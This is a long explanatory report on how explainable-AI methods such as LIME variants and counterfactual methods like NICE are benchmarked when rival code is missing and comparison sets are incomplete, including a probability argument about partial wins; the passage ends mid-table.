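# Comparing explanation methods when rival code is missing and the comparison set is incomplete

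## How explanation methods are compared, and what a missing baseline does to the result

An explanation method is a procedure for finding out why a trained machine-learning model gave a particular output, or what the model's internal parts represent. People want such methods because the models in common use, especially neural networks, compute their outputs using millions of numbers that nobody can understand by reading them. The field is called explainable AI, or XAI, and new methods appear quickly. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review of work from 2014 to 2020, covers 312 papers that each introduce an explanation method. Of those papers, 58% report a quantitative test of their method, and 33% offer only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that look convincing.

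Papers that introduce an explanation method usually include a table in which it scores better than some older methods. Each older method is a baseline, and the baselines a study runs form its comparison set. (Attribution researchers also use "baseline" for a neutral input, such as a black image, from which some methods measure change. This report calls that a "reference input".) Comparison sets are rarely complete. Authors leave out rival methods because nobody released the code, the code does not run in the new setting, or the paper has no room. Readers then have to judge how strongly a win over the included methods suggests that the new method would also beat the omitted ones.

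### Two ways to explain a refused loan

When a bank's model turns down an application, one way to explain the refusal is an attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for its importance. *Benchmarking and survey of explanation methods for black box models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a denial has scores of 0.8 for age, 0.0 for income and −0.2 for education. The positive score means that age pushed towards the refusal, and its size means that age contributed most. Income played no part, and the negative score means that education counted slightly in the applicant's favour.

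LIME, one of the oldest and most widely used explanation methods, generates many altered versions of the application, runs each through the model, and fits a simple linear formula to the outputs, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the attribution. SHAP divides the credit among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory. A third family of methods uses the model's gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes.

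The other way to explain the refusal is a counterfactual explanation: a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. The standard example comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, who imagine an applicant with an income of £30,000. The bank refused her, and with an income of £45,000 it would have offered the loan. In their definition some variables take new values, all the others stay as they were, and the model's score comes out differently. Ideally the change is as small as possible. To find one, they look for the altered application x′ that minimises

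λ(b(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original application, b is the model, y′ is the output the applicant wants, d is a distance between the two applications, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The squared term shrinks as the altered application gets closer to the desired decision, and the distance term shrinks as it gets closer to the original. The distance d is a matter of choice. A researcher who measures distance differently will find a different counterfactual for the same applicant, and both can be true of the model.

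### Why there is no answer key

Researchers test an image classifier by comparing its outputs with labels that people have checked, but explanations have no such labels. Bodria and colleagues point out that anyone who knew the true explanation would not need an explanation method.

Human judgement about which features ought to matter is a poor standard for judging an explanation, because the explanation has to match the model, and the model may rely on features that people wouldn't expect. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), which presents a toolkit for benchmarking explanation methods, gives an example with four features. The correct labels in a dataset depend only on features A and B, but A is correlated with C, and B with D. A model trained on this data may end up using C and D and still be very accurate. An explanation that points to C and D would then be right about the model,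 but it would be marked wrong against an answer key drawn from the data.

Checking whether an explanation reproduces the model's outputs is also not enough to choose between explanations. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) note in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* that two explanations can score about equally on this test and still contradict each other about what drove the decision.

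There is a partial way out, which is to build artificial data where the true importance is measurable. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues start from FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic bird pictures put together from a beak, eyes, feet, a tail, wings and a body. The training data include birds with parts missing, so a wingless bird is nothing out of the ordinary for the model. Take the wings off, fill the gap with the background they covered, and the true importance of the wings is

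g = f(x) − f(x without wings)

where f is the model's output. They carried the idea over to silhouettes, time series and tables of numbers, ran nine popular explanation methods, and found significant limitations in them. But a ranking on cartoon birds may not hold for credit records, and Bodria and colleagues raise this very objection to synthetic tests. For most real models researchers fall back on something less direct.

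### How a faithfulness metric works

The fallback is a faithfulness metric, a score for how well an explanation matches what the model relies on. The most common kind works by deletion. The researcher ranks the features by the importance that the explanation gives them, then removes them one at a time from the top, recording the model's output after each removal. If the explanation is right, the output should fall steeply at the start. The area under the resulting curve summarizes the result in one number, and lower is better.

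In an invented example, a model gives an applicant a 0.90 chance of default. Method A ranks existing debt as the most important feature, and method B ranks postcode first. When a researcher replaces the debt with an average value, the output drops to 0.40. When she restores the debt and replaces the postcode instead, the output drops only to 0.85. Method A scores 0.50 and method B scores 0.05, so A has better identified a feature the model uses, while B's choice has little effect on the output. Agarwal and colleagues use a score of this sort, called the prediction gap on important features, which measures how far the predicted probability moves when the features ranked highest by the explanation are altered. A corresponding score measures the movement when the features ranked as unimportant are altered, and there a smaller movement is better.

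Deletion tests are popular because they do not require a known correct explanation. However, a program cannot simply remove a feature. It has to replace it with something, such as a zero, an average or a blurred patch, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods is highly sensitive to that choice. The altered input may also be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the output can fall because the input is unfamiliar, regardless of how much the feature mattered. Some researchers avoid this by retraining the model on data with the features removed, but they are then measuring a different model from the one they set out to explain.

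A steep curve is also hard to interpret alone, since nearly any ranking will produce some fall. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* therefore advises plotting the curve for a random ranking beside it. The random ranking serves as a trivial baseline, a very simple procedure that any useful method should beat. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) includes a stricter version of this precaution, which is to shuffle or randomise the values in each explanation and score it again before comparing methods. The score should collapse. If it stays high, the metric is responding to something other than the explanation, and every comparison made with it is worthless.

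Deletion is only one of many metrics for evaluating explanation methods. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that counted more than 400, in 41 families. Two metrics can rank the same methods differently.

### What a results table contains

A researcher builds the table by fixing one model, one dataset and one metric, running every method on the same test cases, and averaging the scores. The table has a row for each method and a column for each metric. An arrow beside the metric's name shows whether higher or lower scores are better, and bold type marks the best score.

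The figures below come from Agarwal and colleagues, who ran six attribution methods and a random one on a logistic regression model, using 1,000 test cases from HELOC, a dataset of 9,871 credit records. The columns show the two prediction gaps, and every standard error rounds to 0.00.

| Method | Gap on important features (higher is better) | Gap on unimportant features (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
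| Random | 0.039 | 0.098 |
| SHAP | 0.045 | 0.096 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.046 | 0.096 |
| Vanilla gradients | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| LIME | 0.076 | 0.073 |

Gradient × Input ranks fifth out of six methods in the left-hand column of the full table. Without the bottom four rows, it ranks first, ahead of random and SHAP, a well-known rival. A paper introducing Gradient × Input could report only the three remaining rows and claim an improvement, and every figure would be correct.

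*Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022), a review of how experiments go wrong, makes the general point that a baseline weaker than the state of the art doesn't change the new method's own result but can reverse its interpretation. Rerunning the new method will never expose this problem, because its result was correct.

A more complicated model could produce a different order from the one in this table, because a logistic regression is close to a plain weighted sum, which suits methods that work from gradients. Gradient × Input also leads SHAP by only 0.001. *DocXEval* (2026), a comparison of explanation methods for models that read documents, warns that a difference in rank between two methods may not be statistically significant.

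### Four responses to missing code

An author needs code to run a baseline. The obvious choice is official code released by the method's authors, but for explanation methods it often does not exist. Bodria and colleagues report that most XAI publications have no working implementation. An author without official code has four options, and each introduces a different error.

The simplest way to handle a rival method with no available code is to leave it out. The results table is still accurate, but readers can easily mistake a win over the available methods for a win over all of them. They can't count on a neutral survey to fill the gap either. Bodria and colleagues were not promoting a method of their own, but they wanted to run experiments, so they made a working implementation one of their criteria for inclusion. A method left out of the original paper for lack of code will therefore tend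 to be missing from the survey's benchmark too.

An author can instead reimplement the rival method, working from the paper's text or from older code. Papers leave out details that matter, and bugs seldom make a method better, so the rival's score will tend to be too low. The author also has less incentive to look for bugs when the rival does poorly than when her own method does. Reimplementation is still respectable, and sometimes better, even where official code exists. Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *The Effect of Third Party Implementations on Reproducibility*, a study of recommender systems, list the usual reasons: the original may be slow, buggy, or written in a language the researcher does not know, and putting all methods into one framework means that the same evaluation code scores them all.

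The third option is to download someone else's version. This saves the author work, and she at least did not build the handicap herself. But she inherits its mistakes, as does everyone else who downloads it, so several papers can report the same wrong score for a rival. Hidasi and Czapp inspected six unofficial versions of GRU4Rec, an algorithm that predicts which item a shopper will click next. None had all the features of the official code, and most had bugs. The one in Microsoft's Recommenders collection was a different algorithm under the same name. Hidasi maintains the official version, which gives him a stake in the matter but also makes him unusually well placed to notice what is missing.

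Finally, the author can copy the score reported in the rival's own paper. This avoids reimplementation bugs, but the score comes from a different experiment. A deletion score depends on the model being explained, the test cases and the reference input. If any of these differ between the two experiments, the copied score and the author's own score measure different things.

A published score is useful for checking a rerun. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes seven papers that claimed reinforcement learning improves a language model's reasoning. A team that tried to replicate them found no such improvement, because the papers' scores for the models before this training were well below those already published. The older scores could not have gone straight into a new table, but they were enough to show that something was wrong with the new ones.

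### How much a partial win proves

The following calculation, which is original to this report, estimates how likely a method that beats the rivals in its table is to also beat those left out.

Suppose that k methods already exist and an author adds a new one. Suppose also that the k + 1 scores are exchangeable and without ties, meaning that before anyone runs anything, every order of the k + 1 methods is equally likely. The new method has no built-in advantage. Each of the k + 1 methods then has the same chance of coming top, so the new one beats all k rivals with probability 1/(k + 1). By the same reasoning, it beats m rivals picked at random with probability 1/(m + 1). A method that beats all k has necessarily beaten those m. The chance that it beats all k, given that it has beaten the m in the table, is therefore one probability divided by the other:

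(1/(k + 1)) ÷ (1/(m + 1)) = (m + 1)/(k + 1)

If a new method and twenty existing ones are equally likely to rank in any order, beating one randomly chosen rival gives the new method a 2/21 chance, or 9.5%, of being the best of them all. Beating six raises the chance to 33%, and beating ten raises it to 52%. So even when a new method beats all six baselines in a table, there is a two-in-three chance that at least one other published method does better.

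The same assumptions also give the expected number of untested rivals that are better than the new method. If the new method has beaten m rivals, an untested rival is better only if it ranks first among itself, the new method and the m losers, which has probability 1/(m + 2). After a win over one rival, nineteen remain untested, and on average 6.3 of them are better. After six wins the average is 1.75, and after ten it is 0.8.

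All this assumes that the author picked the rivals at random. If she tested only one rival, and readers know it is the weakest of the twenty, a win barely changes the chance that the new method beats them all. Before any experiment, the new method is equally likely to hold any of 21 positions in the ranking, so that chance is 1/21, or 4.8%. The new method beats the weakest rival in 20 of those positions and beats every rival in only one, so after the win the chance is 1/20, or 5%.

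If the author tests only the m weakest of k rivals, the chance that a winning new method is the best overall becomes 1/(k + 1 − m). With ten of the twenty in the table, that is 1/11, or 9%, about the same as after testing against one random rival. The formula also applies when an author runs all twenty rivals and reports only ten that lost. She can do this whenever the new method beats at least ten of them, which is the same event as beating the ten weakest. Choosing the rivals after seeing the scores is therefore as bad as choosing the weakest on purpose. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* describes cherry-picked competitors as typical wherever a field has no obvious leader.

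### When the assumptions fail

The assumption most unfair to authors is that a new method is no better than the average rival, since people build on earlier work and discard ideas that fail. To allow for this, suppose the new method is as good as the best of w draws from the same pool as its rivals. There are then w + k draws in all, and the new method beats all k rivals when the highest draw is one of its w, which has probability w/(w + k). It beats m randomly chosen rivals with probability w/(w + m). If it has beaten those m, the probability that it beats all k is therefore (w + m)/(w + k). Setting w to 1 gives the original formula. Setting w to 5 describes a strong new method that beats a randomly chosen rival five times in six.

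| Rivals in the table, out of 20 | Random rivals, ordinary new method | Random rivals, strong new method (w = 5) | Weakest rivals, or rivals picked after the scores were in; ordinary new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 24% | 5% |
| 6 | 33% | 44% | 7% |
| 10 | 52% | 60% | 9% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A strong new method does better, but after six wins some published method is still more likely than not to beat it. The choice of rivals affects the figures more than the new method's quality does.

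The best evidence on how strong new methods are comes from outside explanation research. *Top-N Recommendation Algorithms* (2022), an audit of recommender systems, cites an earlier benchmark in which existing and often simpler methods almost always outperformed the latest models. It adds that there is often no clear winner across datasets when people other than the inventors do the testing. If explanation methods behave similarly, w is far from 5. The recommender result may not apply directly to explanation methods, but it means that anyone who assumes newer methods are better should provide evidence.

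Another assumption is that rivals go missing at random. This is false when they are missing because their code is unavailable, and the direction of the resulting bias is hard to guess. Methods with well-kept code tend to be old and famous. If the field has improved since, a comparison set built from available code tends to contain weaker methods, and the right-hand column of the table is nearer the truth than the random one. But some authors may never have released code because their method did not work well for anyone else. In that case the missing rivals are the weak ones, and the table understates the win. A reader who knows the subfield can often tell which missing rival was the serious competitor, which is more useful than any formula here. If the m rivals in the table include the strongest of the k, a win over them is enough to show that the method beats all k, however small m is.

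The last row of the table gives 100% for a complete comparison set, but this is the least trustworthy figure because it holds only if every rival was well tuned. Most methods have settings to choose, such as how many altered inputs to generate, and authors naturally spend more time on the settings of their own method. *Everyone's a Winner! On Hyperparameter Tuning of Recommendation Models* (Shehzad and Jannach, 2023) shows that each of seven recent deep-learning recommenders can be made to look like the state of the art if the others are not carefully tuned. Berling and Svahn (2025), who also study recommenders, repeat the finding and add that researchers often underreport their tuning or apply it inconsistently. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, requires authors to describe how they trained and optimised the baselines as well as their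 own model.

Weak baselines are also fairly common. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* cites a check of 76 papers that claimed machine learning solves partial differential equations faster than standard numerical methods. Sixty of them underreported the performance of the standard methods.

Even researchers with no new explanation method to promote sometimes compare methods under uneven settings. In their test on silhouettes, for example, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues gave LIME 1,500 altered samples per image and KernelSHAP, another method that learns from altered samples, 25. There may be a good reason for the gap, but the results do not compare the two methods at equal effort, and adding more baselines would not have changed that.

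### Three claims of different strength

Authors who print a results table may be claiming any of three things, and an incomplete set damages them very unequally.

The most modest claim is that the new method is better than the methods tested. Missing rivals do not affect this claim, but it does require fair settings for every method in the table, a metric that passes the randomisation check, and a lead larger than the noise. Even then, the claim is only relative. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, searched fifteen surveys for accepted thresholds for a good explanation and found none. Without a threshold, a researcher can show that one method beats another without knowing whether either is good enough to use.

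Many papers modify an existing method and may claim only that the new version is better than the original. That claim needs only one baseline, the original method. If someone changes how LIME generates its altered samples, they can test whether the change helps by comparing LIME with and without it, keeping everything else fixed. Leaving out other methods doesn't affect that result, but a badly configured copy of LIME would invalidate it. An author making this kind of claim is better off spending a week getting the original method right than hurriedly assembling ten other baselines.

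The arithmetic above applies to the claim that the new method is "state of the art", or better than everything published. Supporting that claim requires comparing the method with the strongest existing ones, each running as well as its own authors could make it run. Often nobody can say which methods are strongest, a difficulty that *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* describes as common across machine learning. An author who has tested six of twenty rivals then has good evidence about those six, but only roughly the odds in the table for the other fourteen.

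## LIME variants: half of the published methods lack code

The paper that introduced LIME had 21,343 citations by January 2025, and dozens of the citing papers propose variants meant to fix faults in the original method. These variants mostly target the same few faults, so it should be fairly easy to test whether a new one improves on earlier ones. Many authors never make that comparison, partly because code is missing.

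### Four steps, each open to change

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, divides the method into four steps. The first step defines the features. In a loan application these are the columns of the table, and in a text they are the words, but LIME has to cut an image into patches of similar pixels. The second step makes altered copies of the input. Each copy is described by a list of ones and zeros, z′, where 1 means a feature is kept and 0 means it is replaced, for instance with an average value.

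The third step is the weighted linear fit described in the opening section. Each altered copy has the weight

π(z′) = exp(−D(x′, z′)² / σ²)

Here x′ is a list of ones, which stands for the unaltered input, D is the straight-line distance between the two lists, and σ, the kernel width, sets how slowly the weight falls with distance. Because the lists hold only ones and zeros, D² is just the number of replaced features. If σ² is 2, a copy with one replaced feature has a weight of 0.61 and a copy with four has 0.14. If σ² is 0.5, the weights are 0.14 and 0.0003, so the second copy hardly counts. LIME then chooses the linear formula g that minimises

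Σ π(z′) (f(z) − g(z′))²

where f(z) is the model's output for the altered copy. The fourth step shows the coefficients of g to the user, as a chart, highlighted words or coloured patches.

Changing any of these steps produces a new variant, and just three options at each step would give 81 possible methods. DLIME replaces the random copies with real training records that resemble the input, so two runs give the same answer. S-LIME keeps the random copies but uses a statistical test to set how many it needs. OptiLIME searches for a good value of σ. BayLIME replaces the ordinary regression with a Bayesian one, which can use prior knowledge about the features. LORE fits a decision tree and shows the user a rule, and audioLIME splits a recording into its instruments so that the user can listen to the explanation.

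Some LIME variants have names that differ only in capitalization or a hyphen. S-LIME and s-LIME are different methods, as are GLIME, G-LIME and gLIME. Knab and colleagues twice cite the GLIME paper when describing gLIME.

### Code for about half

Knab and colleagues looked for variants among the papers that build on the original LIME, narrowing them down with search phrases such as "LIME issues" and "LIME improvements". They judged each candidate on its quality, methods and venue, followed up its references, and included unreviewed preprints that offered something new. Their main table lists 48 variants, 20 of which address stability, because LIME can give different explanations of the same decision when run twice.

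They found no available code for about 50% of the methods. They admit that their search was not exhaustive, and methods with working code are probably easier to find than methods without it, so the true share without code could be higher. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) has a smaller list of 13 variants and gives a repository for eight, which is a somewhat better share.

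According to Knab and colleagues, missing code affects which methods appear in results tables. Many papers identify a known fault of LIME, propose a repair, and compare the repaired version only with the original. Papers that also compare against other variants often choose S-LIME or BayLIME because these two have code. Knab and colleagues also criticize authors for picking metrics that confirm their stated contribution.

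A method can become a standard baseline because its code is available, without anyone deciding that it is the best. An author short of time compares against methods whose code runs. The next author includes the same methods so that readers can relate the two papers, and a reviewer who knows both papers will ask a third author to include them too. After a few rounds, the choice of baselines looks like a judgement of quality. The comparison also becomes easier to pass, because variants that lose to the usual baselines are hard to publish, so the published ones are mostly those that beat them.

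Missing code can't be the whole explanation, though. If half of the 48 variants have code, an author today could in principle run about 24 of them, far more than two. Some authors give other reasons. DLIME has a public repository, but *BayLIME* (2020) calls experimental comparison with it and another variant, ALIME, "not sensible" because neither can represent prior knowledge. That argument would be fair if the use of prior knowledge were BayLIME's only claimed advantage, but the paper also claims more consistent explanations, and researchers can measure consistency for all three methods. Differences in data type also make variants look incomparable. *s-LIME* (2022) stresses that earlier extensions, including OptiLIME, were for tabular data only, whereas Knab and colleagues list OptiLIME among the variants that also handle text and images.

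The survey describes a pattern and offers a plausible cause. It doesn't name the papers at fault, count how many compared only with plain LIME, or rerun any experiments. A reader can conclude that many claims of improvement lack support, but can't tell which of them are false.

### What a win over plain LIME is worth

The formula from the opening section, (m + 1)/(k + 1), gives a rough estimate of how much support is missing. Most of the 48 variants do not compete with each other. For example, a method for audio does not need to outperform one for credit records. An author who wants more stable explanations of tabular data would have 15 rivals, namely plain LIME and the 14 variants that address stability and accept tabular data, according to the survey's tables.

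Suppose every ranking of the new variant and its 15 rivals is equally likely, and the author picks baselines at random. If the new variant is compared only with LIME and wins, it has a 2/16 (12.5%) chance of being the best of the 16. Beating S-LIME and BayLIME as well raises the chance to 25%. If half of the 14 variants have code, the author could run eight baselines including LIME, and beating them all would raise the chance to 56%.

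But LIME is not a random pick, because every author in this field starts from its faults. If it is the weakest of the 15, beating it raises a new method's chance of being the best only from 6.25% to 1/15, or 6.7%. Only head-to-head tests can show whether LIME is the weakest.

### Two tests with several variants

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos ran one such test while introducing NDT-LIME, which replaces the linear formula with a neural decision tree, whose yes-or-no splits are made gradual so that it can be tuned like a neural network. They explained a neural network with four hidden layers on eight tabular datasets. They measured fidelity with R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs on altered copies that the simple substitute reproduces. They measured stability as the average similarity between explanations from repeated runs, where 1 means that the explanations always agree in direction.

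The main table compares NDT-LIME with two baselines, plain LIME and a version with an ordinary decision tree. NDT-LIME has the highest fidelity on seven of the eight datasets. An appendix adds ten published variants, which reduces that to six, because GLIME scores 0.825 on the Breast Cancer data and NDT-LIME scores 0.785. On Ames Housing, the one dataset where it didn't rank first in the main table, NDT-LIME falls from second of three to twelfth of thirteen.

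Adding the ten variants changes the results modestly, and NDT-LIME keeps a large lead on some datasets. On California Housing it scores 0.960, while the best added variant scores 0.502. But its loss on Breast Cancer depended entirely on which variants were included. If the comparison had added only S-LIME and BayLIME, the usual pair, NDT-LIME would have kept all seven wins.

The same tables show how the ten variants compare with plain LIME. The counts below don't reflect the size of each difference, and some differences are tiny.

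| Variant | Repository listed | Datasets (of 8) with higher fidelity than LIME | Datasets (of 8) with higher stability than LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLIME | yes | 8 | 2 |
| BayLIME | yes | 7 | 0 |
| S-LIME | yes | 6 | 2 |
| OptiLIME | yes | 6 | 0 |
| MeLIME | yes | 5 | 1 |
| DLIME | yes | 4 | 8 |
| MPS-LIME | no | 6 | 0 |
| KL-LIME | no | 6 | 0 |
| ILIME | no | 6 | 0 |
| GMM-LIME | no | 1 | 0 |

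Plain LIME is usually a weak baseline for fidelity. Eight or nine of the ten variants beat it on six of the eight datasets, so beating LIME there is little evidence of how a new method ranks among the others. Only two variants beat it on the other two datasets.

The order is nearly reversed for stability. Six variants are less stable than plain LIME on every dataset, and the survey lists three of them, BayLIME, OptiLIME and GMM-LIME, as fixes for instability. If these scores are right, LIME is one of the stronger baselines for stability but one of the weaker ones for fidelity.

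The results also illustrate the survey's complaint about metrics. DLIME has a perfect stability score on all eight datasets because it draws nothing at random, yet its fidelity is below LIME's on four of them. An author who reported only stability could claim that DLIME won on every dataset. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos report both scores, including a stability of 0.816 for NDT-LIME on the Digits data, the lowest of all thirteen methods. They argue that this doesn't make NDT-LIME inferior, since a linear formula is stable partly because it is too rigid to follow the model. DLIME's scores suggest they have a point, but authors could make the same argument for almost any flexible method that came last on stability.

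The reversal on stability is not settled. Plain LIME already scores between 0.980 and 0.999 in this experiment, so it shows little of the instability that the variants were built to fix. *GLIME* (2023) reports large gains in stability over LIME, but mainly at small kernel widths, where LIME is least stable, so the two results could both be correct.

The rival methods may also have performed below their best. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos list no repository for four of the ten variants, and all four are less stable than LIME on every dataset. Those methods may be weak, or the versions tested may be poor reimplementations, and we can't tell which from the scores. Even a public repository doesn't guarantee that the test used the original method. *S-LIME* (2021) describes a procedure that adjusts the number of altered copies, and contrasts this with earlier work that adjusts the kernel width. Bouyahia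 and Kalogeratos describe their version as adjusting the kernel width. Unless that description is loose, the row labelled S-LIME reports results for a different method.

BayLIME has a similar problem. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos implemented it with a standard Bayesian regression and an uninformative prior, which they considered the fairest general setting. This removes the feature that BayLIME's inventors thought most important. Changing only the regression also lowered stability on Breast Cancer from 0.997 to 0.940, which is odd because a prior centred on zero normally steadies the coefficients. A bug or an unsuitable setting seems at least as likely as a real weakness. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos have released code for all the compared methods, so any such mistakes can spread to later papers.

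Three of the survey's own authors, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), ran another test in *Beyond Pixels*. They propose a better way to cut images into patches and try it inside plain LIME, S-LIME, GLIME and BayLIME, using 100 images, one main image classifier and five ways of cutting. They had an interest in showing that the cutting matters, but no stake in which of the four variants came out ahead.

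The four variants, including plain LIME, performed almost the same. One test measures how often the classifier's prediction stays the same after the less important patches are replaced. The variants scored between 62 and 64 out of 100 with the new cutting method, and between 17 and 20 with an older one, Quickshift. Stability was measured by explaining each image 16 times and averaging the standard deviations of the coefficients. All twenty combinations of variant and cutting method gave values from 0.010 to 0.012. GLIME was never more stable than plain LIME, and was slightly less stable with two of the cutting methods. The clearest exception was a deletion test, where lower scores are better. With the new cutting method, plain LIME scored 1.12 and the other three variants scored 0.50 or less.

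These settings also made similar results more likely. All four methods used 256 altered copies per image, which appears to fix the number that S-LIME is supposed to choose, and BayLIME again ran without prior knowledge. The images had about 21 patches on average, which the authors suggest is why the variants behaved alike. The test therefore doesn't refute the stability claims in the original papers, but it does show that someone using the variants in this ordinary way would gain little from them and much more from changing how LIME divides the image, a step that none of the three variants changes.

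Each team was promoting its own method, so neither test is neutral. Together they make it doubtful that a variant reported to beat plain LIME will also beat it in another setting, but they are not good enough to show which variant is best.

### More code and fewer shared baselines

Code is easier to get for research on explaining software engineering models than for LIME variants. *A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for Machine/Deep Learning-based Software Engineering Research* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 108 studies from 2012 to 2024. These studies try to help programmers understand the outputs of models that do jobs such as predicting defects or summarising code. About 68% of the studies have an accessible replication package, but about 60% compare their approach with no baseline, and only 8.3% use more than four baselines.

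The 60% figure sounds worse than it is, because roughly a third of the studies apply an existing explanation toolkit to a programming task and may have no new explanation method to defend. The figures are more informative for the fourteen studies that explain models for detecting security vulnerabilities in code. Eight of these used at least two baselines, and only two papers had any overlap in their baselines, which Cao and colleagues call slight. Readers therefore can't combine the separate tables into a ranking. If one method beats A and B and another beats C and D, those results don't show which of the two is better.

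Cao and colleagues attribute much of this to a lack of accessible common baselines, which often forces researchers to write their own versions. Many papers then give no information about the baselines they used. Two tables may therefore show different scores under the same method name because the underlying programs differ.

Releasing more code would help, but a rival's code is of limited use without a common test to run it on. Some of the studies' explanations are numbers, while others are rules, highlighted pieces of source code or English sentences, and no single metric suits them all. The researchers made about 29% of the benchmarks themselves, and many of those are not public.

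A comparison can also mislead when its baselines do run. An earlier study of defect prediction found model-agnostic explanation methods promising after trying them in a single prediction setting. *Explainable Software Defect Prediction* (2021) tested two such methods, LIME and BreakDown, on 32 versions of defect data from nine open-source projects. Neither gave consistent explanations when the setting changed, and a manual check found that none of the explanations reflected the root cause of the predicted defect. Adding more rivals to the earlier study would not have revealed this, because the problem was that it tested its methods under too narrow a range of conditions.

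## Counterfactual explanations: a paper that rewrote its missing baselines

Most of the LIME papers report which rival methods were tested but not which were considered and dropped. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022) reported both in *NICE*, first posted in 2021. They listed eight rivals to their new method for finding counterfactual explanations, gave three rules for choosing among them, and wrote their own code for two that had no code.

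### How NICE finds a counterfactual

NICE begins by searching the training data for the record that most resembles the applicant's but gets the other decision. The model must also have classified that record correctly, so for a refused loan the match might be a past applicant whom the model approves and who did repay. The distance between two records is the sum of the distances on each feature. A categorical feature, such as occupation, adds 0 if the two values match and 1 if they differ. A numerical feature adds

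|a − b| / range

where a and b are the two values and the range is the gap between the largest and smallest values in the data.

NICE then copies values from this neighbour into the applicant's record, one feature at a time. In each round it tries every feature on which the two records still differ, keeps the copy with the highest reward, and stops as soon as the decision flips. If the decision doesn't flip sooner, NICE ends at the neighbour itself, which the model already places in the other class. NICE therefore always finds an explanation if the training data contain at least one correctly classified example of the other class.

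NICE has four versions. NICE(spars) chooses the copy that moves the model's score furthest, so that few features have to change. NICE(prox) divides that movement by the distance the copy adds. NICE(plaus) multiplies the movement by the gain in realism, which it measures with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild the training records. An autoencoder rebuilds familiar records more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so a low error suggests a realistic counterfactual. NICE(none) skips the copying and returns the neighbour.

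Brughmans and colleagues give an example from census data. The model predicts that a 52-year-old woman who works 60 hours a week and has no capital gains earns less than $50,000. Her nearest neighbour in the other class is 54, works 50 hours and has capital gains of $5,178. NICE(spars) changes only the capital gains, NICE(plaus) changes the age as well, and NICE(none) changes all three.

### Eight candidates and six rivals

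A rival method had to work with any model using only its inputs and outputs, accept tables that mix numbers with categories, and have code that ran in Python without further assumptions. The eight candidates fared as follows.

| Rival | How it finds a counterfactual | Public Python code | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | Gradient descent, with several different answers | Yes | Tested |
| CFproto | Gradient descent towards a typical example of the other class | Yes | Tested |
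| SEDC | Replaces values with the average or most common value | Yes | Tested |
| GeCo | Genetic algorithm | Yes | Tested |
| WIT (What-If Tool) | Returns the nearest training record with the other decision | No | Rewritten and tested |
| CBR (case-based reasoning) | Borrows from similar records, changing at most two features | No | Rewritten and tested |
| Growing Spheres | Samples at random, further and further from the original | Yes | Left out: numerical features only |
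| MACE | Hands a series of logic problems to a solver | Yes, with restrictions | Left out: encoding constraints, slow |

WIT and CBR did not meet the requirement for available code, but Brughmans and colleagues included them because both resemble NICE and were simple enough to implement from scratch. They put their implementations online.

The NICE paper did not rewrite MACE, which looks like the most serious competitor. MACE is the only rival the paper marks as guaranteeing an explanation for every case, which is one of NICE's main selling points. Like CFproto and GeCo, it is also marked as aiming for few changes, small changes and realistic results, and as able to handle mixed data. The stated reasons for leaving MACE out are that its code handles categorical features in a way that was incompatible with the other models in the experiment and that its solver is slow.

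The complaint about the code has independent support. *counterfactuals* (Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues, 2023), which describes an R package of explanation methods, notes that MACE's public code is only meant to reproduce the experiments in its own paper. Slowness is a weaker reason for leaving MACE out, because DiCE and CFproto stayed in the comparison despite taking an average of 34 and 13 minutes, respectively, to explain one decision by a random forest. At that rate, DiCE would have needed about 187 days of processor time for the random forests alone. Both methods are faster when they can use a model's gradients, but Brughmans and colleagues withheld these to treat all the methods equally.

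The reason for dropping Growing Spheres is also only partly convincing. The method cannot handle categorical features, but ten of the 40 datasets in the experiment have none. Brughmans and colleagues could have tested it on those ten and reported the result separately.

### How the rewritten baselines ranked

The experiment used 40 datasets and two classifiers, a neural network and a random forest. For each combination of dataset and classifier, Brughmans and colleagues ran ten algorithms (the six rivals and four versions of NICE) on the same 200 decisions, for a total of 160,000 attempted explanations. They ranked the algorithms from best to worst on each decision, averaged the ranks, and used a Friedman test to check whether the averages differed by more than chance would produce.

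The table gives the results for the neural network and omits two versions of NICE. Coverage is the share of decisions for which a method found a valid counterfactual. The last three columns are average ranks, where lower is better. A method ranks better on sparsity when its counterfactuals change fewer features, on proximity when the changes are smaller, and on plausibility when the autoencoder error is lower.

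| Method | Coverage | Average time (seconds) | Sparsity | Proximity | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE(none) | 100% | 0.004 | 5.17 | 5.10 | 3.10 |
| NICE(spars) | 100% | 0.015 | 1.42 | 1.86 | 4.07 |
| WIT (rewritten) | 100% | 0.006 | 5.33 | 5.34 | 3.11 |
| CBR (rewritten) | 62.7% | 0.026 | 4.39 | 5.34 | 6.66 |
| SEDC | 78.4% | 0.046 | 3.16 | 4.10 | 5.31 |
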